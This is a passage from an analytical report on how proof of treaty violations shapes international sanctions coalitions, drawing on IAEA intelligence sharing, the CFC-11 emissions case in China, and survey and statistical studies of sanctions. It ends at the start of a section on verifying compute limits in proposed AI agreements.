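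A government can also share its evidence only with allies it trusts. This may be enough when a few partners can act alone, and American intelligence on the Russian 9M729 missile helped bring NATO to a common position. But a government often needs the votes of states that it can't trust to keep a secret. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the United States trusting Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme while needing the support of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA board. The three Western powers that knew about Fordow had the same difficulty with Russia and China. Private briefings also give allies shared knowledge at best, so an ally that has seen excellent evidence may still wait if sanctions need many participants.

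### Telling an inspectorate in confidence

A government can also share raw intelligence with an international organisation that can keep secrets. The organisation's experts check the intelligence against what they already know, and the organisation then publishes its conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked this way. Once it had rules to protect confidential material, the United States gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

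The IAEA changed in a similar way in the early 1990s. It had mainly checked what states declared, and had missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, the agency then began to accept intelligence from member states about other members. Its analysts compare a state's declaration with evidence from inspections, trade data, satellite images and this intelligence (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

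In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed them alongside the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

Sharing increased, as one would expect if fear of exposure had been holding governments back. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality. The Cold War had just ended, Iraq had lost a war, and the IAEA was gaining stronger inspection powers, so states had several new reasons to avoid building secret plants. The study suggests that confidential channels help to detect and discourage violations, but it did not measure sanctions, so it does not show that these channels produce larger coalitions against violators.

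When a government gives secret evidence of a violation to an inspectorate, the effect on coalitions probably depends on what the inspectorate can publish. If it announces a finding, all members learn of it at once, but they can't check the evidence behind it. Governments that trust the inspectorate can act as though they had seen the evidence, while a friend of the accused can reject the finding. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who complained that the agency had no transparent process for authenticating the intelligence it received.

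This objection is much weaker when intelligence only tells inspectors where to look. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes spy agencies and inspectors as complementary, because spy agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the allegation. If inspectors take their own samples, the spy agency can keep its source secret and other governments can judge the samples.

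Confidentiality also creates problems. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states assumed a few countries known for cyber-espionage could read some of his organisation's files, although the system kept most others out. Governments can also choose whose violations to report. *Briefly Noted* names the United States as the IAEA's most prolific source of intelligence and links this to closer scrutiny of Iran than of Pakistan, an American ally. Outsiders find such bias hard to check because the agency's rules on openness are partly hidden. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015) reported that an important document on the agency's transparency policy was secret.

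### The costs of keeping quiet

A government that hides a violation may have to explain itself later. Kissinger warned in his memo that a deal with Israel would create an "indefensible record", because Washington would be supplying it with jets after agreeing to ignore its nuclear weapons, while telling everyone else not to build any. In the game, hiding evidence lowers a government's payoff by only a small fixed amount. If exposure is likely, the real loss could be much larger, and a government should hide fewer violations than the game predicts.

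Exposure also makes other states wonder what else they have not been told. After the Gulf War, it emerged that the United States had kept quiet about Iraq's nuclear programme during the 1980s. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that concern about such concealment was one reason the IAEA gained more power. An enforcer cannot easily reassure other states by promising to reveal every violation it finds, because it will want to break the promise as soon as it finds one that it cannot reverse and others might copy. An independent inspectorate can make the promise more believable, but it will also publicise violations that nobody can stop.

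It is also hard to establish why a government kept quiet. Burr and Cohen write that neither country's archives appear to record what Nixon and Meir agreed, and that historians still don't know exactly why Nixon overruled his officials. They suspect that Kissinger, who seems to have favoured pressure earlier, changed his position to suit the president. If so, the argument about copying may have justified a decision that Nixon had already made for other reasons.

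Pakistan's case shows how motives for secrecy can overlap. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme, and American officials recognised that publicity would help to organise punishment. Carnegie and Carson use the case as an example of a government protecting its intelligence, but their 2018 article includes it among the five programmes that Washington hid for fear that other states would copy them. They acknowledge there that more than one explanation fits. They reject alliance politics as a general explanation, since India and Iraq were not American allies, but accept that it may have played some part in Pakistan's case.

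American law may have added to the reluctance. Under legislation passed in the late 1970s, revealing a country's nuclear weapons work could lead to sanctions against it, which made disclosure less attractive when Washington wanted to stay on good terms with that country. When penalties are automatic, a government that wants to avoid them may therefore have a reason to withhold its proof.

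## The banned gas CFC-11: public proof without sanctions

In May 2018 scientists reported that someone was making CFC-11, a chemical that destroys the ozone layer and that every country had agreed to stop producing by 2010. The evidence came from routine air measurements that other laboratories could repeat. Because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, it is much harder to hide than Pakistan's nuclear programme was in the 1970s, when the United States could keep quiet about the programme because few outsiders could detect it. Much of the gas came from eastern China. No government penalised China, but by 2019 emissions had fallen back to their earlier level.

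The ban is part of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by the mid-1990s, and developing countries, including China, by 2010. Rich countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries switch to substitutes, and China has received the largest share. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam.

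### Working out emissions from the air

Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 1.7 per cent of the gas disappears each year. The concentration would fall at that rate if nobody released any more, but old foam and cooling equipment still leak, so the real fall is slower. The gap between the natural loss and the measured fall shows how much gas is entering the air.

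Here is a simplified version of the calculation, in parts per trillion:

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | about 247 | about 230 |
| Natural loss per year | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Measured fall per year | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| New gas per year | 2.2 | 3.0 |

One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so annual emissions rose from roughly 53,000 to 72,000 tonnes. Using a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

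CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is uncertain, but a lifetime of 50 years would raise both totals in the simplified calculation by about 15,000 tonnes and barely change the difference between them.

A change in air circulation could also have slowed the fall, by carrying less of the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. The scientists tested this with three-dimensional climate models. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one, so circulation explained only part of the slowdown. The true increase in emissions may have been as little as half the estimate. The concentration gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, and the models reproduced a growing gap only when emissions rose.

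Old stocks were another possible source. In 2008 about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 remained in products, mostly foam. But for leaks to explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. If the cause were demolition of old buildings, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions were falling. New, unreported production was therefore the most likely explanation.

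### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The first clue to the location of the emissions came from an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall each autumn together with those of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. This suggested that the CFC-11 also came from eastern Asia, but did not show which country it came from.

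*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern mainland China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions.

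Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, checked the finding with separate air samples. High readings in Taiwan correlated most strongly with air from eastern China, though only moderately, at about 0.5, according to slides by Adcock.

The CFC-11 case is close to an ideal example of a publicly verifiable violation. Scientists in several places measured the same gas with different instruments and published their methods. None of them needed China's permission, just as nobody needs an operator's permission to photograph a data centre from space. But the method was slow, and the first paper appeared five years after emissions began rising in 2013. Coverage was also incomplete, because few stations could detect emissions from Africa, South America or the rest of Asia. Nobody has traced the remainder of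 the increase, so nobody could be held responsible for it. In 2024 the treaty's members approved $400,000 to assess sites for new stations.

### What the foam companies said

Air measurements could not identify individual companies. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, approached Chinese foam businesses undercover within weeks of the first paper. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. According to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018), investigators had contacted 21 producers, and CFC-11 was about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal alternative. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reported that one company said local officials warned it before inspections.

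*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) summarises EIA's explanation of why some foam makers secretly switched back to CFC-11. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and the next year it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the main substitute. The price of substitutes rose.

EIA handed out its report at a meeting of the treaty's members in Vienna in July 2018. China's delegates praised the scientific paper but condemned EIA for making "baseless accusations" and collecting evidence illegally. They said nine of the companies EIA had named showed no sign of CFC-11. EIA later published laboratory tests that found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies it had investigated. The undercover interviews were easier for China to attack than the air measurements, but they gave inspectors addresses to visit.

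### Inspections and a cautious diplomatic response

China described its crackdown to the other members in the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000. Officials also destroyed three hidden CFC-11 factories, one behind a seafood workshop. They gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards to informers, and began monitoring producers of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.

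The first criminal conviction came in 2020, when a court in Zhejiang province sentenced a factory manager to ten months in prison for buying and using 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years (Hou 2020, *Nation sees 1st criminal verdict for pollution harmful to ozone*). The company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan and lost 1.4 million yuan in profits (EIA, *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*).

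The other governments never formally found China in breach. In Vienna, American scientists presented the evidence to all the delegates together and answered their questions, which made it close to common knowledge. Samoa's delegate said that large producers' violations would waste the efforts of small island states. Japan warned that it might struggle to keep paying into the Multilateral Fund at the same level if recipient countries were still making the gas. In November, 144 members met in Quito, expressed ["serious concern"](#) and asked their scientific panel for a report.

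 China admitted there that its system for monitoring such chemicals was "extremely weak".

The members could have responded more strongly. Their list of responses to non-compliance, agreed in 1992, ranges from assistance and cautions to suspending a country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that involving the Multilateral Fund could lead to either financial penalties or targeted help. The fund's committee chose to cooperate with China. According to UNEP, it welcomed China's measures, suggested an outside study of what had gone wrong, and had China report back. Yang concludes that China's quick response helped it avoid formal blame and a penalty.

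### Why emissions fell

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, which was 10,000 tonnes (± 3,000) below their 2014–2017 average. The region accounted for roughly 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the global decline.

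Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. The timing fits, but two findings call for caution. Officials found only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three hidden factories, a twentieth of what the convicted manager's company alone had used. And eastern China's carbon tetrachloride emissions fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions, which suggests production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the scientists published anything.

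Despite the fall, foam made with the illegal gas will leak CFC-11 for decades. This foam added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the gas to the amount stored in products. But the scientists expect little further damage to the ozone layer if production stays low.

### Managing compliance or enforcing it

Scholars of international law had predicted this kind of outcome. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and others argued in the 1990s that states keep most of their treaty commitments, and that most breaches come from unclear rules, weak administration or economic change. On this "managerial" view, governments should respond with technical help, money, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about who is complying. Sanctions are expensive, fall mainly on weak countries, and may damage the relations the treaty depends on. Exposure can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a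 government that expects to be caught expects to gain less.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that states sign treaties that are easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to simpler music. The important factor is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger penalties.

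They illustrate this with two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If each threatens to suspend the treaty for two periods after any cheating, they can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because no punishment would outweigh the gain from cheating on a deeper cut.

An early agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. From 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which are far easier to check. Ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerial scholars credit how easily compliance could be checked, while Downs and colleagues argue that this worked because violators faced a penalty.

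They also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, since most of the early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it. By 2010 the protocol required more, banning CFC production altogether, but most industries had substitutes by then.

### A breach by companies

At first sight, the CFC-11 case fits the managerial view well. China had focused its inspections on about 50 large chemical producers, while the foam industry was made up of many small firms. Chinese inspectors had not expected CFC-11 to return and lacked the equipment to detect it. After outsiders exposed the problem, the government bought detectors and tightened its rules.

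But the Chinese state had little reason to defend the violation. Using CFC-11 saved manufacturers $150 a tonne, so even 100,000 tonnes a year, a high estimate of unreported production worldwide, would have saved them only $15 million a year. China risked its reputation and its position as the fund's largest recipient. It could also blame rogue companies and punish them without admitting to a deliberate violation. The Soviet leadership could not blame anyone else for the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it had ordered the radar itself, and it took six years to give way. A government that has chosen to cheat for military advantage is unlikely to respond to exposure as China did.

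Chinese courts and inspectors also penalized the companies that profited, and Japan hinted at a penalty for China in its warning about the fund. No one can tell how much that warning mattered, because China began its investigation before the Vienna meeting. It is also unclear whether the repair will last. Since 2022 scientists have detected unexpected emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, and other governments have again suspected China.

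The case also makes it harder to use sanctions to measure how states respond to public proof. Because China acted, other governments never had to decide whether to punish it for refusing, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would have done. A count of sanctions would record zero both for a breach that exposure helped to correct and for one that everybody ignored.

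## What surveys and sanctions statistics show

Historical cases differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of evidence. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read accounts of a violation that differ in only one detail. Statistical studies of sanctions lack that control, but they cover many real government decisions.

### Denials, excuses and UN replies

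In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked roughly 2,800 Americans to imagine two events five years in the future. In one, news outlets report that a country's troops may have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government is reportedly rounding up and imprisoning its opponents. Morse and Pratt also randomly varied whether the country was a democracy and whether it had usually followed international law.

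Participants then read the accused government's response. Some learned only that it declined to comment. Others read a denial, an excuse based on special circumstances, or an argument that the rule was out of date. Some of those who read one of these three responses also saw a reply from a UN expert body. For example, when the government denied the invasion, the UN experts replied that physical evidence and eyewitnesses confirmed it.

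Finally, everyone rated four penalties: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties imposed with partner countries, and material support for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one measure of willingness to punish. The table compares each response with a refusal to comment.

| Response | Example from the invasion story | Effect on willingness to punish | After the UN reply |
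|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Separatists in the neighbouring country did it | −0.16 | Effect gone |
| Excuse | It was self-defence against a country that harbours terrorists | −0.28 | Up by 0.1, but still below the "no comment" group |
| Attack on the rule | Old limits on military force are obsolete | Slightly negative, not statistically significant | No significant change |

The denial reduced willingness to punish by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, and the excuse reduced it by about a third. Denials lowered people's certainty that the government was responsible by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but did not make the act seem less wrong. Excuses made the act seem less wrong without changing that certainty.

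Proof should therefore help more against denials than against excuses, and the UN replies did. Participants could not check the physical evidence the UN body cited, so they relied on its word. Reminding some of them that critics had accused the UN of bias made no clear difference. Even after the UN rejected the excuse, people remained less willing to punish than if the government had said nothing. In real disputes, too, states can oppose punishment without disputing the violation, as when Russia and China vetoed sanctions on North Korea in 2022 without denying the missile launch.

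The denial seemed to work better in the invasion story (−0.21) than in the story about political prisoners (−0.10), perhaps because only the invasion denial blamed somebody else. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would help explain why Russia kept blaming Syrian rebels for sarin attacks instead of just saying the government was innocent.

### What foreign policy officials said

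Late in 2024 Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with officials. They sent messages to about 22,000 LinkedIn users who worked for the foreign or defence ministries of nine countries, including the United States, India and Nigeria. About 2 per cent took part, which left 285 usable responses, 56 per cent of them from Americans. The overall results resembled those for the public. Denials and excuses both reduced willingness to punish, though the evidence for denials was weaker. The UN reply again cancelled the effect of the denial but only part of the effect of the excuse.

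Officials from richer Western countries and those from the Global South seemed to respond differently. Excuses had a large effect on the Western officials (0.64 points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation) and no clear effect on the others. Denials influenced only the officials from the Global South. Among them, certainty about guilt predicted support for punishment, but outrage did not.

The sample was small, and the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. If this pattern is real, good evidence matters most to the governments that a Western accuser finds hardest to recruit.

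The experiments also provide little direct evidence about arms control. Almost everyone understands what is wrong with an invasion that kills civilians, but a misplaced radar or an undeclared centrifuge needs explaining. A denial might work better against a technical charge, and the public might care less even if the charge is proved.

A more basic limit is that every participant read about a public accusation, and none learned what other governments knew. The experiments therefore test whether certainty makes a person more willing to punish, but not whether common knowledge helps governments act together. The laboratory games remain the closest evidence on that second question.

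### Why governments join

One state usually organises sanctions, and the others would prefer to let it bear the cost. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that this leader wins them over by using threats or payments to link sanctions to other issues they care about. Potential partners are more likely to believe its threats and promises if it has already accepted heavy losses or committed itself through an international institution, because backing down would then be embarrassing.

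Martin examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures went together with high levels of cooperation. Her book *Coercive Cooperation* (Martin, 1992) describes many coalitions as the result of one state putting pressure on others. Governments in such coalitions may have joined without being persuaded, much like the foreign banks that stopped dealing with Iran under American pressure.

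The link between cost and cooperation may partly reflect how serious each case was. A leading government will probably accept higher costs to punish a serious offence, and other governments have their own reasons to punish it. Martin also found that when one government joined, others became more likely to join. The sanctioning game predicts this when each government's gain depends on how many others take part. Because of this influence, her model could not predict the size of a coalition with any precision.

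Walentek (2022), in *Reputation or interaction*, uses a simple market to explain why countries are tempted to stay out of an embargo. Two countries sell the same product to the target. If one imposes an embargo, the other becomes the only seller and can charge more. With a straight-line demand curve and equal costs, the remaining seller's profit rises to 2.25 times what it was. The more strictly the first country enforces the embargo on its own companies, the more the second gains by continuing to trade.

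Walentek studied 1,325 sanctions and threats of sanctions between 1945 and 2005, of which only 285 involved more than one sender. He measured each leading state's reputation by how firmly it had stood by its most recent sanctions, up to five. States with a good record were much more likely to lead a coalition. Years of membership in international organisations made little difference to these states but helped those with a poor record.

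Both studies concern governments' doubts about whether others will join sanctions and maintain them. A reliable leader or a long-standing institution might ease these doubts, but better evidence about the violator does not.

### Why coalitions fall apart

By 2000, several statistical studies had found that sanctions were no more successful, or were less successful, when countries cooperated, although policymakers have long assumed that sanctions work better when more countries join. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tried to explain these findings using a well-known collection of cases from 1914 to 1990. Success here means how far the target did what the senders demanded.

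| Level of cooperation | Number of cases | Share of target's trade that was with the senders | Average cost to target, as share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18% | 1.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 20% | 1.9% |
| Modest | 15 | 38% | 2.1% |
| Significant | 10 | 56% | 3.6% |

More than half of the cases involved no cooperation, and fewer than one in ten involved a lot. Larger coalitions hurt the target more, but for unclear reasons they did not win more concessions.

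Drezner tested three explanations. The first was that leaders look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where neither side will give way. But cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, and sanctions with more cooperation did not last longer. The second was that senders unite around a principle, such as respect for borders, and then cannot compromise on it. If this were the cause, disputes over sovereignty should have lasted longer, but they did not.

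The third explanation, that coalitions fail because members drop out, fitted the data. More cooperation was associated with less success when no international organisation supported the sanctions, but with more success when one did. Smuggling was probably not the main problem, because larger coalitions imposed higher costs on the target with or without an organisation's support. Drezner concluded that targets hold out against informal coalitions because they expect members to drop out.

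The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union shows how a sanctions coalition can break down. Eight days after President Carter announced it in January 1980, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of it. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent more than the market price. Argentina left the coalition and in April signed a five-year grain deal. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

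It was common knowledge that Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and that the exporters planned to punish the Soviet Union, since they had promised to do so together in public. The coalition still broke up once one member had a good reason to leave.

Drezner's estimates together also imply that a coalition with the highest level of cooperation but no organisation's support scores about 1.7 points lower than a single sender on the model's scale of success. With that support, it scores about 0.2 points higher. The calculation assumes that targets suffer equal economic losses, though larger coalitions usually inflict larger ones. Even so, it suggests that the organisation mainly helps by stopping the coalition from collapsing. These figures are uncertain because only 24 cases had an organisation's support.

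Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used a larger, newer data set that included threats as well as sanctions. They reversed part of the earlier result, finding that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. In Walentek's sample, drawn from an updated version of the same data, the success rates were 56 per cent for multilateral sanctions and 35 per cent for unilateral ones. Bapat and Morgan also found that the advantage depended on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an institution took part. This evidence weakens the claim that coalitions are counterproductive, but both the older and newer data support the view that institutions help.

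### How institutions might help

Drezner thinks that organisations hold coalitions together in several ways. They can pay wavering members, as when states bordering Iraq received compensation for lost trade. Their regular meetings reassure each government that the others are still taking part. They also give politicians a reason to refuse companies that want to resume trading. In 1993 and 1994, for example, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions on North Korea without UN backing, partly because of awkward financial links between Japanese parties and an organisation of Korean residents. A UN decision would have made it easier for the government to accept the consequences at home.

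The political scientist Alexander Thompson argued in 2006 that Security Council approval also gives other states information. The Council's members have such different interests that a purely self-serving proposal should have trouble passing. A government that cannot judge the technical evidence can therefore treat approval as a sign that the case is reasonable. Because the vote is public, that government also knows that others have received the same sign.

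Morse and Pratt's results only partly support this argument. In an early version of their experiment, they varied whether the reply to the accused government came from the Security Council or from a UN expert body, and found no consistent difference. So for ordinary Americans, the Council's name added little beyond what experts could provide. Governments may see it differently, since they also learn from a Council vote whether the great powers will cooperate.

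If an expert finding is as persuasive as a Security Council resolution, a veto weakens the penalty for a violation more than the evidence of it. The OPCW could still publish findings on Syria, but it could not order states to impose sanctions or give governments the reassurance that comes with a binding order.

### The violations that never happened

Records of sanctions also leave out the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries around the world between 1950 and 2000. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear proliferators a credible threat. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

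This happens because leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they begin. Suppose 20 states want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States for trade and protection. If the threat of sanctions is credible, those 15 never start. The other five do, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. A list of sanctions would show one success in five attempts, although sanctions, threatened or imposed, had stopped 16 of the 20. The policy can therefore look like a failure because the states most vulnerable to it are deterred and never appear on the list.

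Visibility could distort the record in the same way. If monitoring makes exposure almost certain, states that fear sanctions will mostly comply. The states that still cheat openly will be those that can withstand sanctions or have a powerful protector, and other governments will find these states the hardest to punish jointly. Historical data might then show a weak response to public violations even if publicity was preventing most violations. This bias could be large, because sanctions would have worked best against the states that drop out of the data.

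Lists of sanctions also leave out breaches that nobody responded to. They include only sanctions that somebody threatened or imposed, so they cannot show how often governments ignored a breach. Martin notes that without a leader, governments may never organise a penalty, even when all of them would be better off if they did.

The laws behind Miller's finding may also have made the US government more reluctant to expose violations by friendly states, as the archival evidence on concealment suggests. Because his evidence concerns American sanctions, it shows that a single very powerful sanctioning state can deter violations, but it doesn't show that coalitions form once a breach is proved.

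### Which violators get punished

In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow asks why only some of the states that tried to build nuclear weapons faced sanctions or military threats. He counts 18 states that have tried since 1940, excluding the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Nine of the 18 sought weapons while they were members of the treaty.

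Kaplow first estimated how strongly each state supported the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, based on which of 22 related agreements it had joined. A statistical model weighted the agreements differently, because joining a demanding agreement is stronger evidence of support than joining one that almost every state signs. He then recorded, for every pair of possible punisher and violator in each year from 1957 to 2001, whether the first had threatened or imposed sanctions on the second, or had considered attacking its nuclear sites.

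States whose treaty memberships suggested strong support were less likely to become targets of sanctions. Many legal scholars would expect the opposite, since a state that breaks a promise seems to deserve more punishment than one that never made it. Kaplow argues that governments see a generally cooperative state as less dangerous and easier to persuade. If so, governments may respond very differently to two equally well-proved violations, depending on what they expect each violator to do next.

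The study has an important weakness as evidence about visibility, because Kaplow dates weapons programmes with hindsight. He acknowledges that other governments may not have known about some of them at the time. If a state went unpunished in a given year, its neighbours may have been sympathetic or may not have known about the programme. As a check, he repeated the analysis using only programmes that had been running for at least one, two and five years, and the results did not change. But even five years may be too short, since Iran hid its uranium imports for more than a decade.

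Kaplow argues that secrecy would bias his results only if strong supporters of the treaties were better at hiding their programmes, which he considers unlikely because those treaties bring more inspections. This is a reasonable defence of his conclusion, but the study treats secrecy only as a possible source of bias, so it cannot show how much difference exposure makes.

### Whether violations spread

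A state may respond to another state's violation by copying it. In Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, each state complies as long as it expects enough others to do so. Some would comply whatever others did, while others comply only if almost everyone else does. When a violation comes to light, states lower their estimate of overall compliance, and those that were only just willing to comply may start to cheat. Each new violation can then lead another state to cheat.

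Kaplow found strong support in data on nuclear non-proliferation violations for the idea that a poor record of compliance leads to more violations and a good one to fewer. This fits what American officials feared when they kept quiet about some nuclear programmes, but Kaplow tested the idea on what states did rather than on what those officials predicted.

Other changes could partly explain this pattern. Kaplow notes that no state began a new nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s, after South Africa, Brazil and Argentina had given theirs up. He reads this as success leading to more success, but the end of the Cold War also reduced the threats that had made some states want these weapons. Both his papers also take the dates of weapons programmes from the same earlier list. It records when programmes ran, not when other states found out about them, and a secret programme cannot discourage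 others until somebody reveals or suspects it.

Kaplow expects a treaty's record to matter more when verification is strong, because a long period without discovered violations then suggests that states are complying. Under weak verification, the same record might only mean that violations are hard to detect. If so, better monitoring would give more influence to both a clean record and an exposed violation. An exposed violation might lead more states to impose sanctions, but if they failed to act, more states might also copy the violation.

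### A direct test

None of these studies compares violations that any government could check with violations for which the evidence was secret. Drezner's variables include the cost of sanctions, the target's stability and its past relations with the sender, but not how well the sender could prove its case. Walentek distinguishes security disputes from trade disputes but does not classify cases by the strength of the evidence.

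A direct test would have to start from a list of violations, not a list of sanctions, so that it included breaches that governments ignored. For each violation, researchers would record the date on which:

- the first government detected it;
- other governments received private briefings;
- somebody made a public accusation;
- evidence that any government could check became available;
- an international body issued a finding;
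- the violator admitted it.

These events do not always come in the same order. After the Salisbury poisoning, most of the expulsions came before the public could see the best evidence about the suspects. A second group of researchers, who had not seen the dates, would record how many governments imposed penalties, and how quickly, how severely and for how long. Keeping the groups apart would prevent knowledge of the outcome from influencing judgements about the evidence.

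The main comparison would be of the same violation before and after the evidence for it improved. Governments choose when to publish evidence, so the most useful cases would be those in which neither the accuser nor the violator controlled the timing. A leak or a scientific paper can reveal a breach this way, as the first study of CFC-11 did.

There may be too few cases to give a clear answer. If joint sanctions followed 20 per cent of suspected violations and 50 per cent of publicly verifiable ones, researchers would need about 39 violations of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a difference. Kaplow's list of states that sought nuclear weapons has 18 entries. A usable study would have to combine nuclear, chemical, biological and missile cases, which differ in how much they frighten other governments.

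An experiment could fill part of the gap by separating what officials know from what they think others know. Each participant would read that Borland, the imaginary state from earlier examples, has built a banned nerve-agent plant, and that the participant's own government has seen convincing proof. In one version, the participant does not know whether other governments have seen the proof. In another, each government has seen it privately. In a third, they all saw it together at an open meeting. Participants would then say whether they would recommend joining a trade ban and how many other countries they expected to join.

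If only certainty about the violation matters, officials should give the same answers in all three versions. If common knowledge matters, they should be most willing to join the ban after the open meeting, especially when they have also read that it will fail unless everyone takes part.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. A comparison of two versions would need nearly 800 participants to detect an effect as large as that of the denials in Morse and Pratt's public survey. That would take about 60,000 invitations if officials responded at the same rate as the LinkedIn users who completed their survey. Officials would also be answering without having to impose a trade ban that would cost their countries money, so researchers would still need to compare the answers with what governments did after real violations.

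## What proof of a broken AI agreement would look like

No AI treaty is in force, so nobody has broken one. But several groups have drafted agreements in enough detail to show what would count as a breach, and engineers have begun testing ways to detect one. Their work lets us estimate which breaches any government could check for itself and which most would have to trust an inspector to confirm.

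### What the proposals would limit

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting it. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough guide to how capable, and how dangerous, the model may be. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

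*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only four set numerical limits. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The strictest would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

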